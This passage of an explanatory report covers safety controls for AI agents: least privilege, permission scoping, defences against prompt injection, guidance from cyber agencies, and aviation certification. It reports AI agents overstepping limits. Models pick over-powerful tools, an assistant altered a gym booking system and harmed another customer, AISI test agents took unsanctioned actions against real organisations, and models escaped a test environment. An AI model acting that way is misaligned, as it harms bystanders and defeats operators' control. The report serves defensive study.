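The case is strongest for robots. An agent that only processes invoices has no movement to monitor, but it still needs one check on its plan and another on current conditions, such as whether a supplier's account has changed. According to the paper, a single component could also be enough if it reproduced the three stages internally, so the argument is more about when checks must happen than how many separate products a company needs. Nobody can yet reliably estimate the probabilities, because an agent's runs are not independent samples and its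 working conditions change.

### Least privilege

Limiting what an agent can reach reduces the damage from errors that nobody predicted. Least privilege means giving a component only the access its current task needs. An agent asked to summarise an email, for example, doesn't need a tool that sends or deletes one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies this principle to which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what the call specifies (such as the recipient or amount), what data comes back, and what authority a helper agent inherits.

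*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that systems rarely achieve least privilege in practice. General-purpose agents do many kinds of task, and it is hard to predict what access each will need. The results in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) are a reason not to leave the choice to the model. The study tested 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three narrow tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could do the job. Six models used a powerful tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios. The worst, Qwen3-8B, did so in 64.9%, while three models, including GPT-5.2, stayed below 10%.

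Models chose powerful tools more often after temporary faults, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 began with a powerful tool in only five scenarios, but it switched to a powerful tool in 13 scenarios after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. Instructions in the prompt helped only a little once tools began to fail. Models released since then may choose better, but a limit set outside the model does not depend on the model's choices.

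### Permissions for each task

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of limiting an agent's permissions by task. He wrote 600 tasks for six departments of an invented company and labelled each with which of 15 permissions it needed. A small language model trained on 500 of the tasks predicted which permissions to grant for each of the other 100. The agent could not receive any permission outside its department's list.

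Noyan gave each permission one to three points for risk and measured the share of points each safeguard removed, compared with granting everything. Department lists alone removed 27.9%. Adding the task-by-task predictions raised this to 84.4%. But 21% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed, so they would fail or have to wait for a person. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system must keep this below 10% and reach a set level of precision. None of the 12 combinations of model and settings met both conditions. In the main comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks but granted an unneeded one in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model.

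The 84.4% figure includes permissions removed by mistake, so a system that granted no permissions would score 100%. Exposure is also different from harm, and the study did not measure losses. If a person has to deal with each of the 21 affected tasks per 100, at the $5 per review assumed earlier, the cost averages $1.05 across all tasks. The narrower permissions are worth that cost only if they reduce the expected loss per task by more than $1.05.

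### Hiding a tool until the agent needs it

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a system that narrows an agent's access at each step. The system shows the agent a risky tool only if the tool is on the best route to the goal and a trusted step has authorised it. For example, it hides the email-sending tool until it has confirmed the recipient. This is meant to stop an attacker from triggering a dangerous action by hiding instructions in something the agent reads, which is known as prompt injection.

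The evaluation used 182 tasks and a library of about 100 tools. Eighty of the tasks also had three attacks each. The simulated agent obeyed every injected instruction it could, which made it a worst case.

| Tools the agent can see | Average risky tools visible | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26 | 100% | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
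| Those it could run now | 1.51 | 75% | 100% |
| The next one needed | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| The new system, low risk penalty | 0.15 | 0% | 89% |
| The new system, default penalty | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |

Surprisingly, more tasks failed when the penalty for risk was lower. The system scores each route as its number of steps plus the penalty times its risk, where a high-risk tool counts as 4, and picks the route with the lowest score. For example, a goal might have a four-step route with no risk and a one-step route that uses a high-risk tool. With a penalty of 0.5, the risky route scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and the safe route scores 4, so the system picks the risky one and cannot continue because the tool is not authorised. With a penalty of 2, the risky route scores 9, so the system picks the safe one. At the low setting, half of the tasks that required authorisation failed.

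The results followed the same pattern across seven commercial and open models. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 25% with the next-tool method to zero, every model completed the tasks that needed authorisation, and the average task used about 17% more text.

The zero follows almost directly from the design, since an agent cannot call a tool that the software withholds. It holds only if an attacker cannot forge the authorisation. The design also offers no protection once the tool is available. For example, after the system has confirmed Dana as a recipient, the agent could still send the wrong file or write to someone else.

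*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) addresses that gap by restricting which sources may supply each detail of a tool call. In its example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report an issue in a named software project. Hidden text in one PDF names a different project. The PDF may supply the contents of the tables, but only the user may supply the project's name, so the checking software rejects a call that uses the name from the PDF.

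In a replay of 3,746 security-sensitive events from existing tests, the software accepted no unsafe action. It allowed all 3,813 harmless actions in another set and matched the correct answer in 2,554 of 2,556 checks. When the researchers treated all sources as equally trustworthy, it wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have denied, which is good evidence that separating the sources matters. The researchers have not yet tested the software against a live attack by someone who knows the defence, which is a harder test than a replay.

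### Where these methods fall short

STPA depends on the people who carry it out, because it produces no rule against a loss that nobody thinks of. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to search for causes, partly to help new analysts who get stuck and partly to reveal gaps. Language models can also help, but *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an analysis tool that uses one and finds new hazards, including a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

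People can also make mistakes when they turn a plain-language requirement into a formal rule. The calendar agent's first requirement forbids revealing personal reasons for a change, but the formal version lets attendees see all the details of their own event. If the user types "moved because of my treatment" into the work meeting's description, the email can include it without breaking the rule. A proof that the agent obeys the rule would not reveal this mistake. Automatic translation is even less reliable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark, language models preserved the meaning of only 24.8% to 34.2% of descriptions when translating them into a formal planning language.

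Checking actions one at a time can miss a harmful sequence. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their risk labels have this limitation because they apply to single tools. Blocking individual actions may also not be enough for an agent to complete its task safely. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service-style tasks in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The reviewers say other researchers need to replicate this single study.

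Rules on sequences of actions, like those for the calendar agent, help only with combinations that someone has foreseen. The problem grows when several agents share work. One agent might be able to read salary records and another to email outsiders, so together they could leak records that neither could leak alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such combinations across a company's agents before deployment, then using the results to decide where to add an approval step or remove a permission. Since no analysis will find every combination, Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually increasing the agents' exposure to real consequences.

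## Industrial plants and office systems: the rules of national cyber agencies

A hazard analysis covers one system at a time, but national cyber security agencies advise many thousands of organisations without knowing what each one's AI agents can access, so they recommend limits for whole classes of work. In December 2025, nine agencies advised operators of industrial plants not to let language models make safety decisions. In May 2026, six of them advised organisations in general to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

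### Operational technology and functional safety

Operational technology (OT) is the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes. It opens valves at a waterworks, balances the load on a power grid and unlocks the doors of a building. An OT failure can flood a town or release a toxic gas, while failures in office IT, which handles information, mostly lead to lost money, time or privacy.

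The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote the December guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), with seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance uses "safety" only for functional safety, meaning protection from physical harm that depends on control systems working correctly. One example is a cut-off that stops a boiler when the pressure gets too high. Security is separate, because a controller can open the wrong valve even if no intruder can get into it.

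Industrial plants used automation long before language models existed. Many controllers run ladder logic, a set of fixed rules that an engineer can read line by line. Many plants also have a safety instrumented system, separate equipment that shuts a process down when a reading crosses a set limit. These existing systems are the baseline for judging any AI that might take over their work.

### Which AI runs where in a plant

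Engineers commonly divide a plant's computers into layers using a scheme called the Purdue Model. CISA and ASD list established and potential uses of AI at each layer:

| Layer | What it contains | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors, and devices that move or switch things | Supplies data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1: Local controllers | Computers that regulate one process or production line | Small pre-trained models detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
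| 2: Local supervision | Control-room screens and software for one process or line | Predictive models find early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: Site-wide supervision | Production management and historical records | Predictive models estimate when equipment needs maintenance; other models recommend actions to operators |
| 4 and 5: Business networks | Office IT | Agents and language models improve business processes; AI looks for threats in plant and office data |

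Layers 0 to 3 typically use predictive models trained for one narrow job, such as estimating wear from vibration readings. Language models are typically used in layers 4 and 5, sometimes on data copied out of the plant. A language model in the business network can misread that data and write a bad report, but the error reaches the machinery only if a person or another system acts on it.

### The exclusion of language models from safety decisions

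According to CISA and ASD, AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently in an industrial setting, and that it can produce plausible but false information that an operator might act on. The results could include unsafe operating conditions, damaged equipment and halted production.

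The guidance gives further reasons for caution. Developers usually build some randomness into a language model's output, so the same readings may not produce the same answer twice. A model can also become less accurate as the plant changes and its data stops resembling the training data. When a model makes a mistake, engineers may be unable to find out why, which delays the repair and complicates any audit. A model may also respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing requirements, or fail to meet the standards for safety certification.

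The agencies give no measurements of how often language models make errors, and they don't say what error rate would change their minds. The exclusion is still easy to defend, because a fixed pressure limit gives the same answer every time and engineers know how to test it. A plant that keeps a language model away from its pressure cut-off gives up very little useful work and avoids a loss that could include deaths.

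It is less clear which systems the exclusion covers. "AI such as LLMs" could include other kinds of machine learning, yet the table lists small models that help a controller maintain a safe state, which sounds like a safety function. The agencies most likely mean language models and systems that are similarly hard to predict.

Advice is another grey area. If a model wrongly reports that a valve is closed and an operator acts on the report, the operator has formally made the decision even though the model caused the error. The agencies recommend training operators to check AI output against independent sources, such as temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses.

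### A worked example: maintaining a generator

Before adopting AI, operators should ask whether an established technology would do the job. CISA and ASD want them to compare the options on security, performance, complexity, cost and safety, and to consider whether they have the staff and equipment to maintain an AI system. The agencies illustrate this with a fictional organisation whose industrial generators keep failing, causing long stoppages and high repair costs.

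The organisation considers an AI system that would detect potential equipment failures 30 days in advance. The organisation identifies the team that schedules maintenance, the repair workers and the equipment owners as stakeholders. It then lists what the system needs, including past sensor readings, maintenance records and the ability to process large amounts of data in near real time. The main risk it names is that a wrong prediction leads someone to replace equipment too early.

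Next come limits that the system must respect:

- It must protect the data it collects, both in storage and in transit, and log any access or change.
- Collecting the data must not use more than 80% of the network's bandwidth.
- False alarms must be rare, and alarms must include enough context for operators to act on them without becoming fatigued.

Finally, the organisation defines success as 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness, a standard measure of how productively a machine runs. The system must meet these targets within limits, so one that cut downtime by 40% but overloaded the plant's network would fail the assessment.

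The example does not define "rare", and the right number depends on how often generators fail. The agencies advise operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives. Suppose an operator checks 1,000 generators, of which ten will fail within 30 days. The system catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the 990 healthy machines, or about 50. About 50 of its 59 alarms (85%) are therefore false.

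Whether that is acceptable depends on what people do after an alarm. In this example, whose figures are also invented, each failure would cost $50,000. If each alarm leads to a $2,000 inspection, the operator spends $118,000 to prevent nine failures that would have cost $450,000. If each alarm instead leads straight to a $20,000 replacement, the false alarms alone waste $1 million. The system is therefore worthwhile only if a person checks the equipment before replacing it.

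The assessment also fails to list a missed failure as a risk. A miss leaves the plant no worse off than before if crews keep up their routine inspections, but much worse off if they have cut back because they trust the system. Another gap is that the assessment compares the AI with current practice and not with a simpler alternative. If an ordinary vibration alarm could cut downtime by 20%, the AI would add only five percentage points, and the organisation would have to decide whether that was worth the extra complexity.

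### What happens when the AI is wrong

The guidance accepts that AI in a plant will sometimes fail, and much of it concerns how to limit the consequences.

The first precaution is to send data one way. CISA and ASD prefer designs in which the plant pushes selected readings or summaries out to the AI system, and the AI system has no standing connection back in. An intruder who takes over the AI then cannot use it to reach the controllers, and an agent that misunderstands its task cannot reach them either. However, bad advice from the AI can still reach the plant through a person.

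The agencies also call for operators to be able to return every process that uses AI to conventional automation or manual control, and to set their own performance and safety thresholds that trigger the switch. Emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Because some devices now come with AI built in, contracts with equipment suppliers should let the operator turn AI features off.

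Manual control works as a fallback only if staff still know how to run the plant by hand. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose these skills, so a plant could have a manual mode that nobody is able to use in an emergency. They recommend training to maintain the skills, and regard regular human involvement in decisions as part of it.

When a person steps in depends on what the AI does. If it only makes recommendations, operators can review them through their existing process for approving plant changes. If it directly influences the controls, problems can escalate before anyone notices, so the agencies advise operators to limit such control without a human in the loop. If the AI updates the control logic, a safety threshold, a reading from a different sensor or a change in the plant's state should trigger human intervention.

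### Five kinds of risk in office systems

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which ASD (2026) released on 1 May, is about agents in IT systems. The six agencies behind it divide the risks into five kinds and describe a scenario for each:

| Kind of risk | What goes wrong | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, then changes contracts and approves payments with the agent's permissions |
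| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure | A customer-support agent relies on permission checks made at start-up, so an attacker who controls an add-on can reach billing and refunds |
| Behaviour | An agent acts in a harmful or unexpected way | An insider asks an update agent to install a patch and also clear the firewall logs, and it does both |
| Structural | Errors spread between connected agents | Agents keep handing unclear tasks to one another until the system is overloaded, and some accept others' invented results as true |
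| Accountability | Nobody can trace the cause of an action | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and scattered logs do not show which one was at fault |

In the purchasing, support and update scenarios, the damage depends mostly on the agent's permissions. A more capable model might refuse to clear the logs, but it could do little about an outdated permission check. The scenarios therefore support setting limits outside the model. But they are illustrations, and ASD's ACSC does not estimate how often any of them happens.

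### Low-risk tasks only

ASD's ACSC and its partners conclude that organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Suitable tasks are repetitive and well defined. Even for these, the agencies want organisations to consider the full range of solutions, because a simpler one may carry less risk. The December guidance gives the same advice for industrial plants.

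The agencies do not define "low-risk", but they recommend classifying each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also recommend that a person approve system resets, outbound network connections and the deletion of critical records, which are clearly not low-risk. For high-stakes actions, they recommend requiring several agents to agree before a person gives final approval.

This seems inconsistent, since an agent confined to low-risk tasks should not be resetting systems. One explanation is that a low-risk task can include a dangerous step. For example, an agent doing a routine database cleanup might delete a table. Another is that the safeguards were included for readers who would ignore the main advice. Either way, it is up to the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is required.

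The agencies also recommend STPA, and they want agents to stop and ask a person when they are uncertain.

### Later advice matches controls to autonomy

On 24 July, ASD (2026) responded to an OpenAI test in which models left their test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. ASD still encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI for cyber defence, where it considers agents a potential "force multiplier". It advised them to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and then expand an agent's autonomy, privileges and scope as confidence and assurance grow. The May guidance had also recommended gradual deployment, but it advised using agents only for low-risk tasks, whereas the July note treats low-risk work as a starting point.

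ASD kept the stricter rule for individuals. On 11 August, ASD (2026) advised them to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to review and approve what the agents do. It was responding to an incident in Australia that month, in which a user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes and the assistant altered the booking system to reserve them earlier than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change.

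The case exposes a weakness in that rule. Booking a gym class is a very low-risk task, and the user could reasonably have thought the advice allowed it, but the way the agent did it harmed a stranger. Sorting tasks by risk is therefore not enough without limits on the actions an agent can take to complete them. The booking system should also have refused the change, and ASD advises online services to look for such vulnerabilities.

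The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agentic AI on 20 August. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice followed several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. One occurred in July at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, including an attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to break out of a closed environment. It found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

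The NCSC advises organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, an organisation should then decide how much risk it will accept and choose controls to match. An agent that only makes suggestions needs fewer controls than one that can change live systems without review. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends human oversight, technical limits and a named person or group responsible for the agent.

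The NCSC describes four levels of restriction on an agent's network access. The lowest lets the agent connect to anything, and the highest allows no external connection, with the model running on a local machine. The NCSC describes a similar scale for how far the agent's computer is separated from other work. It also suggests that organisations might first run experiments during office hours, when people are available to watch, and allow overnight or weekend work once the controls have proved effective.

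Organisations must always be able to "pull the plug". Turner notes that this may mean cutting the agent's network access and its link to the model as well as stopping the program. The AISI incident shows the limits of an off-switch. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had already warned on 4 August that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough, as quoted in UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour*.

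Matching controls to autonomy is more useful than a flat rule for an organisation that has good reasons to let an agent do more. But the method relies on the organisation's own tolerance for risk, even though the harm may fall on others. The gym customer had no say in how much risk the assistant's user would accept. HSE addresses this by setting a stricter limit for risks imposed on the public. The NCSC has no equivalent limit, though it encourages organisations to make their agents' activity easy for outsiders to trace.

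### When would the exclusion end?

One objection to the May advice is that organisations already use agents for more than low-risk work. The advice itself opens by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support "mission-critical capabilities". Margaret Cunningham of Darktrace, a security company that contributed to the December guidance, writes in *AI agents securing the path from intent to action* (2026) that companies are putting agents into production while standards and controls remain unsettled. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC itself envisages pairs of agents that find weaknesses in a network and defend them without necessarily needing a person to intervene.

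Widespread use may only show that organisations are adopting AI faster than they write rules for it, not that the use is safe. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) cites a survey by the training organisation SANS in which 41% of organisations used generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy, while 39% used it informally with no policy. Still, advice against riskier uses protects few people when many readers have already decided not to follow it, which is a practical reason to explain how to control those uses.

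A more serious objection is that a fixed exclusion includes no test for when to lift it. ASD's ACSC partly answers this. The caution applies "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature", and in the meantime organisations should put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They should increase an agent's independence in steps and use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce its role.

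The agencies do not regard the limit as permanent. They describe a procedure for relaxing it, but do not say what error rate would be low enough, how much testing would demonstrate it, or who would declare the standards mature. They also warn that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. That is a good reason for caution, but it means an organisation that wants to exceed the limit has no accepted way to show that it is ready.

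Zeltser suggests that security teams keep a table of what each agent may do, with a separate autonomy level for each kind of action. For example, an agent that removes phishing emails could read every mailbox freely but need approval to delete a message permanently. Each entry names an accountable person, the events that would reopen the decision, and the date the permission expires. The expiry date forces someone to look at the evidence again, but it does not settle how much evidence is enough. The generator assessment comes closer to settling that because it sets numerical targets before anyone adopts the system. An agent's operator could likewise set target error rates in advance, using the staff or software that now do the work as the baseline.

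The lack of a test matters less in a plant than in an office. A safety instrumented system already does its job well, so a plant loses little by excluding language models for decades. In an office, the alternative to an agent may be a backlog or a tired employee, so every year of unnecessary exclusion does harm.

None of this advice is binding. CISA and ASD state that following their guidance is voluntary, although operators must still obey the safety and security laws that already apply to them. The May guidance includes a disclaimer that it is general material and not legal advice, and the NCSC plans to replace its interim advice with formal guidance. An organisation that gives an agent high-risk work therefore breaks no rule in these documents, but after an accident it may have to explain why it did not follow the advice.

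## Aviation: levels of automation and the proof of rare failure

The cyber agencies do not say what error rate would be low enough to lift their limits. Aviation regulators have set such figures for decades and have learned how hard it is to prove that a system meets a very strict one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) are now working out how to hold AI to the same standards.

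### EASA's levels

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels by how the system and its user share the work. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about EASA's latest concept paper, explains how the agency subdivides the upper three:

| Level | What the AI does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Low automation | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Nobody uses the output directly for a decision |
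| 1A: Augmentation | Sharpens what a person perceives | The person |
| 1B: Assistance | Helps a person choose a decision or action | The person |
| 2A: Cooperation | Carries out actions that serve the person's goal | The AI within limits; the person can override it at any time |
| 2B: Collaboration, or human-AI teaming | Shares a goal and a picture of the situation with the person | The AI within limits; the person remains mainly responsible |
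| 3A: Advanced automation | Decides and acts with full authority | The AI; a person at a distance steps in when alerted |
| 3B: Advanced automation | Decides and acts with full authority | The AI; no person is involved |

The biggest change comes between Levels 2 and 3, where authority passes from the person to the AI. EASA still wants some oversight at Level 3. One option is an independent system that monitors the AI in place of a person.

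This scale measures human involvement, as do the five user roles of Feng and colleagues, so EASA separately rates how much damage a failure could do. A Level 1 advisory system can therefore face strict requirements if bad advice could endanger an aircraft.

### What the European proposals cover

EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It would set detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised machine learning. In supervised learning, a model trains on examples with known answers, such as photographs labelled "runway". In unsupervised learning, it looks for patterns in unlabelled data.

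The proposal leaves several techniques for later:

- reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards
- knowledge-based systems, which reason from a store of facts and rules
- hybrids of these approaches
- generative AI

Language-model agents are therefore outside it. They are generative, and Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, give language models as an example of hybrid AI.

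Proposed Issue 03, a concept paper that EASA released for comment in June 2026, goes further. According to EASA (2026), it adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (also called knowledge-based systems). The blog post reports that it also covers language models, and would allow off-the-shelf ones under strict limits on how critical their work may be. It excludes artificial general intelligence because nobody can currently certify it. The concept paper is not law, but it shows manufacturers what the law may later require.

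Neither document had become a binding rule by 10 September 2026. On that date, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, was still to come. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 sets of rules that the agency may amend, on subjects from airworthiness to drones and air traffic control. In the meantime, manufacturers can seek approval for single products under special conditions.

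### The FAA starts from single products

EASA writes general guidance and then applies it to products. The FAA starts with individual products, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. It keeps its existing rules, settles new questions for each product in a document called an issue paper, and expects broader standards to follow.

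Their main example is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. It recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, which otherwise takes much more computation. Collins and the FAA chose it because a bad recommendation would do little harm and the pilot decides whether to follow it. Collins submitted the network's design and operating conditions, a description of its training data, and test results. They then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The FAA did not relax its requirements, even though the network was only one part of a larger system.

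The regulators also disagree about what to examine. A committee of European and American experts is drafting a joint standard, ED-324, that focuses on how developers build a model. The FAA prefers measurements of the finished model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and its behaviour on inputs it was not designed for. The FAA has a point, because a careful process can still produce a bad model, but measurements are also limited when the permitted failure rate is very low.

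The two agencies are trying to reduce these differences. In June 2026 they agreed to align their approval processes and speed up the introduction of automated flight deck technology, according to *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026).

### Worse failures must be rarer

For large passenger aircraft, the permitted failure rate depends on what the failure would do. The worse the effect, the lower the rate, and the more rigorous the development work, which engineers grade from D up to A:

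| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour | Development level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

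People in the industry usually quote the last figure, as in JDA Aviation Technology Solutions' *The promise of AI's power and application of Aviation's 10⁻⁹ safety risk*. Regulators derived it from the accident record. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them, so regulators set a limit of one such accident per 10 million hours for all systems combined. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit among them.

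Machine learning is so far limited to components whose failure would be minor or major, the two less severe rows of the table. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not at first accept machine-learning components at level A or B, because there is little operating experience with them and no accepted way to assure them. The first version of ED-324, which the committee had scheduled for mid-2026, also covers only levels C and D.

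### The rule of three

Suppose a component fails with probability p in each hour, independently of every other hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

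p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on a failure rate at about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure. If the true rate were higher, the trials would have had at least a 95% chance of producing a failure. The bound is 1% after 300 clean trials and 0.1% after 3,000. Even a perfect component would get these bounds, because the test can only rule out higher failure rates. The rule also applies to the sample of prescription renewals in a medical pilot program in Utah.

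Engineers would need three billion hours of testing without a failure to show, by testing alone, that a component fails less than once in a billion hours. That would take one aircraft flying day and night roughly 342,000 years, or a thousand aircraft 342 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and any change to the component would, strictly speaking, restart the count.

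The lower levels are much easier to test. Demonstrating a failure rate of one in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours of testing, which a thousand simulated copies could run in under two weeks if the simulation were realistic enough. The regulators' line between levels B and C therefore falls close to the point where testing stops being practical, although that is not the reason they give.

### What engineers use instead

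To show a failure rate of one in a billion, engineers estimate the failure rates of physical parts from long use and combine them, rather than flying an aircraft until something breaks. They assign no rate to software mistakes and rely instead on design assurance, which means disciplined development with checks at every stage. They write down what the software must do, trace each piece of code to a requirement, and test every part of the software.

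That method does not work well for a neural network, because the network's behaviour comes from data and nobody can trace one of its internal numbers to a requirement. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can exercise every neuron, so the usual measure of how much of the program the tests cover becomes meaningless.

EASA's substitute is learning assurance. Developers must show that the training data is accurate and represents the conditions of use, test the model on separate data, and quantify how much worse it may perform on inputs it has not seen. They must also show that the model installed on the aircraft behaves like the one they trained. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA does not specify which tools and processes developers should use, so how to meet these objectives remains an open question.

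Redundancy lowers the reliability that must be proven for any one component. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, so critical functions have backups. If two channels each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if 1% of failures affect both channels, perhaps because they share a software error, they fail together about once in 10 million hours, which is a hundred times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. Two agents built on the same language model have this problem, which Reid and colleagues call monoculture collapse.

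A monitor is a simple program that checks a complicated one. In the Collins example, a few lines of ordinary code could reject any altitude above the aircraft's ceiling, and engineers could verify those lines completely. The monitor would not catch an altitude that merely wastes fuel, so monitoring works best when a dangerous output is easy to recognise. Similarly, EASA reasons that an AI tool engineers use on the ground may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

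Engineers can also limit when and where a component operates. AIN (2024) describes an example from EASA's earlier guidance, a camera-based landing aid that pilots may use only in daytime, in good visibility and on hard runways. These limits leave the developers fewer conditions to test. Inside Unmanned Systems describes an experimental Boeing taxiing system that also relies on the crew, who monitor it and can disconnect it at any time.

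### Assumptions that language-model agents break

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent. An agent that misreads a figure early in a task carries the mistake into every later step, so a hundred steps don't count as a hundred independent trials. Separate tasks may not be independent either. If a tester gives an agent 3,000 refund requests with almost the same wording, the agent may pass or fail nearly all of them for the same reason, which makes the test much weaker evidence than 3,000 independent trials.

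The system must also stay the same. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the code around the model may adapt an agent's behaviour in response to feedback. The supplier may also replace the model. After either change, earlier test results describe a different system. The FAA avoids this problem by limiting its first approvals to "learned" AI, which no longer changes, and excluding "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in use.

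Finally, the test has to cover the inputs the system will receive. The designers of a landing camera can list the runways, light and weather it must handle, but an agent that reads email can receive any text, including text written to mislead it. An attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it, so an agent that failed on one message in 10,000 during testing could fail on every message the attacker sends.

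Developers can restore some of these conditions by freezing the model version, clearing the agent's memory between tasks, and accepting requests only through a form with fixed fields. Each restriction makes the test results more meaningful but also makes the agent less flexible and more like a workflow.

### Language models in the cockpit

Work on language models in aviation is at an early stage. Most of the AI uses Waller listed in November 2025 were computer vision, such as spotting other aircraft or runway debris, and optimisation, such as managing traffic flow. At EASA's conference in September 2026, language models were still treated as a subject for research.

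The conference also featured FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit assistant that was one of ten finalists EASA chose from 50 entries in a competition. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, designed it to organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty while the crew makes a decision. Kairós says the pilot still decides and the crew can trace the software's reasoning, which would put the assistant at Level 1. Ryan does not say whether FOR-DEC AI uses a language model, and reports no error rates or trials with pilots. The competition's winners were chosen by a vote of conference attendees, which is not evidence of safety.

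As in an industrial plant, bad advice can do harm even when a person makes the decision. EASA warns that people may trust AI too much or too little, and that placing a human in the loop "is not enough". A useful trial would therefore compare the crew's decisions with and without the assistant, including in cases where its advice is wrong.

### Would such targets block safer systems?

Outside aviation, a target of one in a billion could do harm. Suppose staff make a dangerous mistake in one case in 1,000 and an agent in one case in 10,000. (These rates are invented.) The target would exclude the agent, and over a million cases the staff would make 900 more dangerous mistakes than the agent would have.

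This is a good argument against copying the number, which came from the accident record of aircraft and an assumption about how many ways they can fail, but it doesn't rule out setting a target. For this task the agent is compared with the staff, and about 3,000 independent cases without a dangerous mistake would be enough to show that it is no worse than they are. The agent in the example would have a 74% chance of passing that test. A larger test that allowed a few mistakes would give it a better chance.

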